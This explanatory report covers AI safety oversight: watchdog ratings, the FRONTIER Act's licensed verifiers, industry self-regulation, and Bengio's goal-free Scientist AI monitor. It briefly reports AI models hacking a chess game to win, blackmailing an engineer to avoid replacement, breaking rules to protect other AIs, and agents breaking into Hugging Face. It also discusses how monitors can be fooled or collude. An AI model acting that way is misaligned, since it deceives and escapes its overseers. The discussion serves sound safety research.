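| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not rated | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The panel thought even the leading companies had no credible plan for controlling such AI.

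The index's gap between Anthropic and Mistral is large enough to be meaningful, but small changes in grade are not. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because it scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. It would have kept its C+ if about three panellists had each raised one of its grades by a single step. The index also gives OpenAI's overall grade inconsistently, as C in its table and C+ in its text.

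SaferAI, a French nonprofit, produces a narrower rating. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI gave a reason and a suggested improvement for each of its 780 scores, so companies can see what to change. A company that adopted the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would score 54%.

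Both ratings put Anthropic first, but they are not independent of each other, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it grades frameworks. How good a framework looks also depends heavily on the scale. The institute's panel gave Anthropic's framework a B-, while SaferAI gave an earlier version about a third of the possible marks.

### Better practice or better paperwork?

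A rating based on documents, such as SaferAI's, rewards a company for documenting its practices. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it cannot judge how well companies protect their model weights because they seldom disclose this information. A company could therefore raise its grade by publishing a good policy that it does not follow, and a company with sound but secret precautions would get a poor grade.

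The record since 2024 suggests that companies' disclosure has improved more than their commitments. The first AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C and every other company a D+ or lower, according to a summary on the DeepLearning.AI forum, so the top grade has risen by one step in four editions. Five of the nine companies now publish and update safety frameworks, and Meta moved up from sixth place to fourth partly because its new framework is more detailed. In the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped their promises to pause. Axios covered this retreat in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already criticised companies for lacking independent oversight and measurable thresholds, and the next edition repeated both criticisms.

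The ratings may not have caused the better disclosure. Companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, and they would have had to do much of this even without the ratings.

A company can also weaken a promise without weakening its practices. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it did not lower any of its existing safeguards. The company also began publishing risk reports, which METR has since used to criticise it in detail. It is hard to say whether these changes have made Anthropic less safe, but watchdogs can now examine the company more easily, even though they have a weaker promise to hold it to.

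Outsiders found one gap in OpenAI's testing before a related attack became public. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their work on a model only after a period of broad use inside the company. The index advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before it began. Axios reported on the index on 7 July, and nine days later Hugging Face announced a break-in that had begun in one of OpenAI's internal tests. Following the advice might not have prevented the attack, which came from a test rather than ordinary internal use, but the panel had correctly drawn attention to the risks of models inside the company.

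### Going to someone with power

Campaigners have achieved the most when they took a complaint to an official who could act on it. In late 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. Public Citizen had already been urging California's attorney general to examine whether OpenAI was following its charitable purpose. In early 2025 a coalition of Californian charities and foundations asked for the nonprofit's assets to be protected. In April the campaign Not For Private Gain, whose supporters included former OpenAI employees, law professors and Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in charge.

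In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to keep its nonprofit in control. It said it made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The final conditions that October made the nonprofit's control binding, but campaigners did not get a properly independent board.

It is uncertain how much of this the campaigners caused. Delaware had opened its review before most of them wrote, and Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over the same plan. The attorneys general might have demanded nonprofit control anyway. But the campaigners supplied legal arguments and former employees willing to speak, and made it harder for either office to approve the plan quietly. They could also appeal to an attorney general's legal duty to protect charitable assets. No official has a comparable duty to enforce most of the promises in a safety framework.

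In 2025, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute, for information about their funding and communications. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinner time with a subpoena for his private messages about California's AI safety bill, SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case, so it was reasonable to ask who was behind it. Encode and the Midas Project said that Musk did not fund them.

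Asking whether a litigant is paying for friendly briefs is an ordinary use of a subpoena, but it is harder to see why OpenAI needed an opponent's messages about a state bill to defend itself against Musk. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on "mission alignment", said publicly that this "doesn't seem great". The legal work is a trivial expense for a company of OpenAI's size, but a nonprofit with a handful of staff may have to put aside other work to respond. Its experience may also discourage other small groups from criticising OpenAI.

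Appeals to the White House have produced less. On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models before their wider release. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that security might justify withholding some parts, but wanted to know the standards and how the process works. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller developers.

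The letter matters to watchdogs because they cannot tell whether a government review was thorough without knowing what it covers. But the president, unlike an attorney general supervising a charity, had no obligation to answer. A month later, Austin (2026) was still complaining in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that officials and executives were settling the rules in private meetings.

### Helping insiders to speak

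A watchdog without inside access can still learn what is happening in a company if an employee discloses it. In May 2024, leaked documents showed that OpenAI had been making departing staff promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Within days, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released most former employees from the promise. At Meta, a whistleblower exposed the cross-check system, and the Oversight Board then used the information to get it reformed. In both cases, documents were more useful than opinions would have been because the company could not plausibly deny them.

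The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, supports people at frontier developers who want to raise concerns. One of its services lets employees ask independent experts questions without revealing their names or their employers' secrets. This helps someone who has seen a worrying test result but does not know whether it is dangerous or routine. Other organisations offer lawyers who can explain what employees may safely disclose and to whom.

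The law protects whistleblowers unevenly. General whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and a company can take a serious risk with an AI model without breaking any law. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, but an engineer in another department who discovers the same problem may not be protected.

Companies' own whistleblowing policies are not yet adequate. With help from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, the Future of Life Institute compared the policies of nine companies and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. The better policies let staff report anonymously and cover subjects such as breaches of the safety framework, but even these scored at or near zero on how the company investigates reports and checks that its reporting system works. The institute's panel also thought that several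 companies behaved worse than their policies, and singled out Meta, which had a reasonable policy but had enforced an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers came after the panel had finished its work.

### Present harms and future catastrophes

Watchdogs disagree about what to scrutinise. The AI Now Institute, in New York, concentrates on surveillance, workers' rights and the power of large technology companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in London, studies how AI affects people and society, and has argued that testing a model in isolation cannot show that it is safe in use. Groups like these worry that talk of human extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming, and flatters the companies by making their products sound all-powerful. AI Now has also warned that relying on audits can strengthen the industry, because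 inspectors argue over details while the companies' basic plans go unchallenged.

Groups concerned with catastrophe answer that society can correct a biased product after it appears but may not get a second chance with an AI that escapes control. They can also cite AI agents' break-ins to real companies' systems in 2026 as evidence that their concerns are no longer remote.

The 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and graded companies on alleged links between chatbots and suicides. But one panellist called the developers' usual list of dangers "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". The institute behind the index concedes that the index probably understates present harms, because it relies heavily on standard tests that miss, for example, a user's growing dependence on a chatbot.

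Critics focused on catastrophic risk often want the same things as AI Now, such as access for independent researchers and protection for whistleblowers. They differ more over remedies. A company could satisfy many of these critics by restricting access to a dangerous model and testing it thoroughly, but AI Now would still object to how much power the company had.

### Donors and mandates

Watchdogs also face questions about their own independence. The Future of Life Institute received $10 million from Musk in 2015 and a much larger gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. Its page *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* records that the institute also launched what it called a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in 2026. Revanur helps to grade OpenAI, which sent one of its subpoenas to her organisation, Encode.

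Musk's past donation to the institute does not seem to have helped his company xAI, which got an F. The institute's own campaigning is a more serious problem. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, one rewards companies for answering the institute's survey and another for endorsing a statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. If the panel weighted every indicator equally, these two would make up about a thirtieth of the overall grade. That is too little to change the broad ranking but enough to move a company across a grade boundary, and the index would lose almost nothing if they were removed.

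The institute publishes its evidence along with the grades, so a reader who distrusts the panel can regrade the companies. But it keeps individual panellists' grades secret, so readers cannot check whether Revanur marks OpenAI more harshly than the others do. Publishing the grades without names would not fully solve this, but it would show how far the panel disagreed.

Nobody elected these watchdogs, a complaint Austin also makes about Sam Altman and the other executives who decide how much risk the public should accept. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Another poll found that 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. Answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording and do not show that people would support any one group's programme.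 But a watchdog needs less of a mandate than a developer or a regulator does, because a company can ignore a rating it thinks is unfair.

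## Should overseers be licensed by law or set up by the industry?

A developer can ignore a bad rating, and in most cases it can decide whether to let an outside assessor in. Three plans from 2026 would change this to different degrees. A bill in the US House of Representatives would make the largest developers hire government-licensed private verifiers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning their own standards body. Six companies have promised the White House that they will bring in outside auditors. The bill would give overseers by far the most power, but Congress has not passed it.

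### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also state how far outsiders took part in assessing each new model. Neither rule requires a developer to hire outside assessors, so a company could probably comply by stating that it had used none. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, but it does not require outside audits.

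The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could matter a good deal. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but signing is a convenient way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is compulsory.

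### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) counts five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill came out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, each of which carries the duties of the tiers below it:

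| Tier | Who is in it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None, but it must report on new models and serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, over three years | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, over three years | Continuing assessment of whether its framework and safeguards are good enough |

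A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That is a weakness, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power.

Very large developers would also face a broader assessment, because the yearly audit would not judge whether the framework is strong enough. The assessment would cover their governance, monitoring and safeguards as well as the framework, and would include models that only their own staff use. Only an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, could carry it out. Applicants for a licence would have to submit a plan setting out their test methods, staff qualifications and procedure for prescribing corrections. The Under Secretary could license them only after finding the whole plan adequate.

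Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Under this permissive standard, a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits could pass despite a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. The verifier would also have to estimate the benefits, and the developer would have a commercial interest in high estimates.

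The rules on conflicts of interest are firmest for the yearly audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Licensed verifiers would have to disclose their funding, check their own staff's interests and demonstrate independence from the AI industry, but the Under Secretary would write the detailed rules. Those rules would have to address the fact that a verifier working only for very large developers would earn all its income from the industry it was supposed to be independent of.

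### What follows from a failed review

A verifier would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold bad findings from the Under Secretary. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will correct any faults, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether those corrections are enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

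A developer could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to respond or breaking its own safety framework. But if the verifier finds the framework itself too weak, the developer can reply on time and decline to change it, with no clear penalty. The verifier could therefore get access, have its findings published and require a response, but it could not block anything.

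Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if they are wilful.

Suppose Corvane, the invented developer with a failed pathogen test and a launch planned for Monday, were large enough to need a licensed verifier, and the verifier learned of the test the Tuesday before. If the result overturned an earlier favourable report, the verifier would have seven days to report that and Corvane seven more to reply, by which time the model would be on sale. Under the faster emergency procedure, the verifier would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, by Friday, and the Secretary could suspend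 the launch over the weekend. State attorneys general who had signed up for such referrals would also be told, and one of them could ask a court for an injunction because Corvane would be breaking its own framework. If neither the Secretary nor a court acted by Monday, Corvane could launch.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers would have up to a year after the first licence was issued to hire a verifier, so if nobody qualified for a licence, they would never have to hire one.

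The bill had not become law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Democrats will control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what kind of AI legislation they would pursue.

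### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He wanted the industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need first-rate engineers and a lot of computing power. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

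One proposed model for AI oversight is FINRA, the self-regulator of American brokerages. FINRA is a private body with member firms on its board, but its authority comes from the law. Most brokerages that deal with the public must belong to it, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

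The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. The group's name was still tentative, and no chief executive had been reported as appointed, though the companies' working group had considered several well-known people.

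The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. How it would enforce these standards is unsettled. Without legal backing, it could not stop a company that disliked a ruling from leaving. The founders could sign contracts that penalise leaving, and insurers or large customers could refuse to deal with a developer that lacked the authority's approval. Either would be stronger than a promise to comply, but FINRA does not have to rely on its members' customers to enforce its rules.

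### The White House accord

On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump. He called it "morally binding", which in practice means voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Press accounts describe these as:

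1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and the risks they pose;
2. internal teams that audit the controls and deal with the problems they find;
3. outside auditors or evaluators who check whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the findings and the company's response.

This structure is sensible, and large companies use something like it for their finances, but its third layer is underspecified. Desai (2026), the head of an assessment firm, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may act as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could comply with the accord by hiring the firm that designed its safeguards and asking it a few narrow questions. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is correct. The evaluators'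 own standard, AEF-1, could supply some of the missing rules if the companies adopted it.

The accord now has a timetable. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. After meeting the task force, the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. A deadline makes it easier to notice a company that has done nothing, but it doesn't help identify one that has chosen an undemanding auditor.

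### The three routes compared

| Test | FRONTIER Act | Standards Authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the overseer? | The developer, from verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | The founding companies choose the first leadership | Each company |
| Who pays it? | The developer hires it, under rules still to be written | Mostly the industry, in Hassabis's proposal | Each company |
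| What may it see? | Everything reasonably necessary, without redactions | Models before release, in Hassabis's proposal | Whatever the company agrees to show |
| What may it publish? | Its findings, through redacted reports that the developer must release | Undecided | Whatever the company agrees to |
| What can it stop? | Nothing itself, but the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model | Undecided | Nothing, unless the board acts |

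The bill is clearly stronger than the accord on access and on the power to stop a model. On the first two tests, the bill is closer to the accord than its licensing system suggests, because developers still choose the firms that will judge them.

### Capture by companies or by politicians

An overseer is captured when it comes to serve the people it is supposed to check. The Standards Authority would start out close to captured, because three of the companies it judges would write its rules and choose its leaders. A rule that public governors must outnumber industry governors, as they do at FINRA, would help. It would also help if a federal agency could reject the authority's rules, as the founders originally wanted.

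Defenders of self-regulation can reply that a president may capture a government regulator. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under presidential control. Events in 2026 lend this argument some support. The Center for American Progress reports that in June the administration made "unprecedented" use of export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access, and that it later reportedly completed a framework for frontier models without publishing it. A developer in that position cannot easily tell what officials require.

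The FRONTIER Act would give much of its power to one political appointee, the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could suspend a model without the agreement of the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary also appoints. The department is already being criticised for its dealings with the industry. Hendrix and Jackson quote Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker, promising to investigate "corrupt abuse of power" there over chip exports, though the abuse is so far only alleged.

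But the bill also limits the Secretary. A developer could demand a hearing on a first order and get a decision within 30 days, and it could challenge a final order in court. The Secretary would have to publish final orders with reasons. No other official, including the president, could use a different route to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so the bill would give Anthropic more protection than it had in June. The public would have less protection against a Secretary who is too friendly to the companies, because the bill provides no appeal against a decision to do nothing. Even so, a statute's rules are public and Congress can question those who apply them, whereas three companies could weaken their own standards at a private meeting.

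### Would developers shop for a lenient verifier?

Under the bill, verifiers would compete for a handful of very large clients. A strict verifier might lose a contract worth millions of dollars a year to a more lenient rival, much as factories in Gujarat could find auditors who skipped some of the measurements. Auditors certified by the Standards Authority would also be tempted to be lenient, and so will the firms that sign contracts under the accord this month.

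Competition between verifiers also has advantages. Nobody yet knows the best way to assess a frontier developer, and several verifiers using different methods will probably learn faster than one. A sole verifier could become slow or too close to the developers it assesses, with no rival to expose it.

The bill offers some protection against lenient verifiers. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The Under Secretary could also order a fresh assessment at any time to check the verifier's findings. Similar rechecks improved auditing in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to order any. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were really independent.

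Two things, however, would weaken the pressure on verifiers to be careful. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct, so careless ones would have little to fear from the courts. This would protect small firms from ruinous claims, but it would also protect firms that don't follow proper practice. The threat of losing a licence is also less credible in a small market. If only two verifiers existed, closing one would leave every very large developer with the other, so an Under Secretary might prefer to overlook many failings. Assigning verifiers to developers and paying them from a common pool would deal with the cause of the problem, but the bill does neither.

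### Developers of open models

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate". His complaint is especially relevant to developers that publish their models' weights, because companies that keep theirs private might write a standard that requires developers to monitor every user or withdraw a model on demand. A developer can do neither once other people have copies of the weights, so the standard could amount to a ban on open models even if nobody had proposed one.

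The founders can reasonably answer that an open model that helps people make weapons cannot be recalled, so its developer needs stricter checks before release, and that Gomez's company would gain from lighter rules. Three developers can also agree on a standard much sooner than thirty can. But the founders could let open developers, academics and civil-society groups vote on the standards without requiring them all to agree. If they don't, the cartel accusation will be hard to rebut, and agreements between competitors about when to release products may also lead to antitrust suits.

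The FRONTIER Act treats open models more carefully. Its thresholds would exempt most small developers from outside checks. For developers it does cover, releasing a model's weights counts as a substantial change that requires a new risk assessment, and the Under Secretary could require a verifier to examine it. The bill's emergency orders extend to modified versions of a suspended model, but in practice they could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

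All three routes have trouble reaching foreign developers. The accord's signatories are all American, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish open weights and did badly in the *AI Safety Index*, have not joined. An American regulator could do little about a model on a Chinese server except restrict its use in the United States.

### Can the government do the work?

Part of the case for public authority comes from OpenAI itself, whose *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, says the US government has capabilities no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing facilities. A private verifier assessing whether a model could help build a biological weapon may not know which details would be useful to an attacker. Government specialists might know, but often could not tell the verifier.

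The weak points of licensing are money and staff. Licensing verifiers takes fewer experts than inspecting every developer, but the Under Secretary would still need people who can tell a good plan for testing a frontier model from one that only looks good. The bill allows expert panels to advise on licences but provides no dedicated money for licensing. The fee it would charge developers would cover only the cost of a register of large developers. In June a House committee advanced a separate bill to put CAISI, the government's testing centre, into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without similar support, the Under Secretary might have to approve verifiers largely on trust.

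A government can contribute without licensing anyone, as Britain's does. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute offers to help companies develop technical standards and says it does not want to impose requirements. This uses its testers' experience well, but a developer can accept the help without following the advice.

Industry standards could also make a licensing law easier to run. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to consider existing best practice when setting minimum requirements for assessments, so the Standards Authority could supply much of the technical detail. Auditors hired under the accord would gain some experience and could later apply for licences. A law would add access, a duty to answer and somebody with the power to stop a release, all of which participants in a voluntary scheme can withdraw.

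The bill would bar states from enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. This would probably displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though lawyers could argue for years over what counts as "new". Developers would have one set of rules, but states could not demand stricter audits if the federal ones proved weak. Florida has already gone further than either state law by asking a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

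Voluntary oversight could also delay a law by making one seem unnecessary. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the White House accord as a positive step in many ways but acknowledges that it leaves questions unanswered. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters that it was only "a start".

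## How would an AI that only predicts check AI systems that act?

Overseers will need AI to help them read the records of other AI systems. Anthropic, for example, relied on Claude to review the records when it searched for break-ins by Claude models. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has proposed a different kind of checker called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. It would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true, including the statement that a particular action will cause harm. Ordinary software around it would block any action whose predicted risk was too high.

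### LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the idea. He explained in *Introducing LawZero* that he had become alarmed by tests in which AI models deceived people or tried to preserve themselves. In one, a model that was losing at chess hacked the computer to win. In another, a model blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced.

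LawZero started with about US$30 million. Verdict's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero* lists Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and a philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the backers. The Gates Foundation later gave a major grant, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. Soltys's (2026) *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will help pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada.

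None of these backers is a frontier developer, so a company whose models LawZero criticised could not retaliate by cutting LawZero's budget. The two governments have an industrial motive as well as an interest in safety. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) mentions LawZero as a possible partner in an alliance meant to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. The sum is large for a nonprofit, but it is less than half of 1% of what Anthropic owes under its contracts in a single year.

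LawZero (2026) announced its first board appointments in January, with Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation, as chair. LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand* lists other directors, including a former California Supreme Court justice, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Ardern sits on a separate advisory council. Bengio leads the research and is co-president with Sam Ramadori, who previously ran a company that uses AI to make buildings more efficient. Bengio is also a director, as is Valérie Pisano, the head of Mila, the AI institute he founded, so the board is not fully independent of the scientist whose work it supervises. LawZero has no authority over any developer, so a company would use Scientist AI to screen its agents' actions only if it chose to or a law required it.

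### Why a checker should not have goals

In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio described two kinds of monitor that developers use today. One is a small model trained to recognise a particular harm. It takes little computing power, but a much more capable agent may find harmful actions that it fails to flag. The other is a full-sized language model, which is harder to fool but was trained in a similar way to the agent it watches, and Bengio compares it to a prison guard who might be corrupt.

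He thinks both main stages of this training can give a model goals that nobody intended. Models first learn to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for answers that people like or for completing tasks. A model can earn approval by flattering its users, and a model that pursues almost any goal has some reason to avoid being switched off. A monitor with such habits could tell a developer that a model was safe because the developer wanted to launch it. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, also cite research in which models broke safety rules to protect other AIs. A monitor that did this might cover up for the system it was supposed to check.

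Bengio accepts that nobody has shown the companies' methods will fail. Their monitors have also done useful work, such as raising the June alarm before the attack on Hugging Face. A more honest monitor would not have changed OpenAI's decision to continue the test, but one that could block actions might have stopped the agents.

LawZero divides agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (means of acting on the world). A thermostat has a goal and one means of acting but almost no intelligence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a good deal of all three. LawZero wants Scientist AI to be highly intelligent, with as little goal-directedness and as few affordances as possible. Bengio compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. Restricting Scientist AI's affordances would not be enough, because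 even a system that only outputs probabilities can influence the people who read them. Its designers must also avoid giving it an incentive to bring about a particular result.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) first set out the proposal at length. It proposed three uses for Scientist AI: helping human scientists, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping researchers build more advanced AI safely. The early design had one component to invent theories about the world and another to answer questions using those theories. A much more detailed version followed in July 2026.

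### Separating claims from facts

Scientist AI would learn from much the same text as today's language models, but LawZero would label the text first. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every record in the training data take one of two forms. A communication act records that somebody said something, along with details such as the source and date. A factual observation records something as true, and the designers would allow it only for direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements. Everything else would count as a communication act.

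For example, a press release would enter the data as "Company X stated on this date that its product is safe". The record is true even if the product is dangerous. A claim from the Flat Earth Society would be recorded the same way, and the system should give the claim itself a negligible probability because it conflicts with so much other evidence. The labels also make room for language that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because the statement "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" has a truth value.

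An overseer could then ask the system whether an engineer would call a piece of software safe and, separately, whether it is safe. An ordinary language model has learned mainly to answer the first question, even when the user means the second. The distinction would help in checking agents, because the system would treat an agent's account of what it was doing as a claim to be explained.

In subjects such as history and psychology, the training data would contain many claims but very few verified facts. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the system, whenever it tries to explain why someone made a claim, to estimate the probability that the claim is true. It can also consider other explanations, such as the speaker's beliefs or motives. A single hidden fact will often explain many records. If a chemical is poisonous, that would explain laboratory notes, medical reports and a manufacturer's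 sudden change of recipe. Bengio and colleagues assume that the system will usually favour explanations of this kind because they account for more of the evidence more simply, but say that this assumption needs testing.

### The Predictor

The main component is a neural network called the Predictor, written Q. Given some context x and a statement y, it outputs Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with an initial estimate and updating it correctly on all the evidence:

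Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here P₀ is the prior, or initial probabilities, and Dₙ is the n labelled records in the training data. The prior gives more weight to theories that take fewer words or symbols to state.

Suppose that Company X's product has a 50% chance of being safe, and that companies describe 95% of safe products and 80% of unsafe ones as safe. Company X's statement that its product is safe then raises the probability only to 54%. If the product also passes an independent test that 90% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones pass, the probability rises to 84%. The Predictor would have to make equivalent updates across an enormous number of connected statements, without being given the percentages. No computer could do that exactly, so a neural network would have to approximate it.

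Training would use a score that reaches zero only when the Predictor's answers match the posterior on every question. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor that aims at this target honest, meaning that it reports what the evidence supports and does not adjust its answers to achieve some effect. An honest Predictor can still be wrong. More computing power should bring its answers closer to the posterior, but the posterior itself may be far from the truth if the data are poor.

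The Predictor would keep no memory of earlier questions, so it would have more difficulty carrying out a plan over many answers. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that the system would estimate how reliable each of its answers was, so that it could reject a question when its answer was unreliable, which is much more useful to an overseer than a confident guess.

### The Explainer

Some questions need more than a quick estimate. For these, a second trained component, the Explainer, would suggest relevant hypotheses in ordinary language, and the Predictor would estimate how probable they are. Similarly, sketching a proof can make a conjecture more believable to a mathematician.

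Suppose an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, an example that Lu and Bengio use, and an overseer asks whether the patch will cause an outage. The Explainer might generate the hypothesis that the login service depends on the code the patch removes. If the Predictor assigns this hypothesis a 20% probability, and puts the chance of an outage at 40% if it is true and 1% if it is false, the overall chance of an outage is 8.8%. In practice, the system would sample several sets of hypotheses and average the results.

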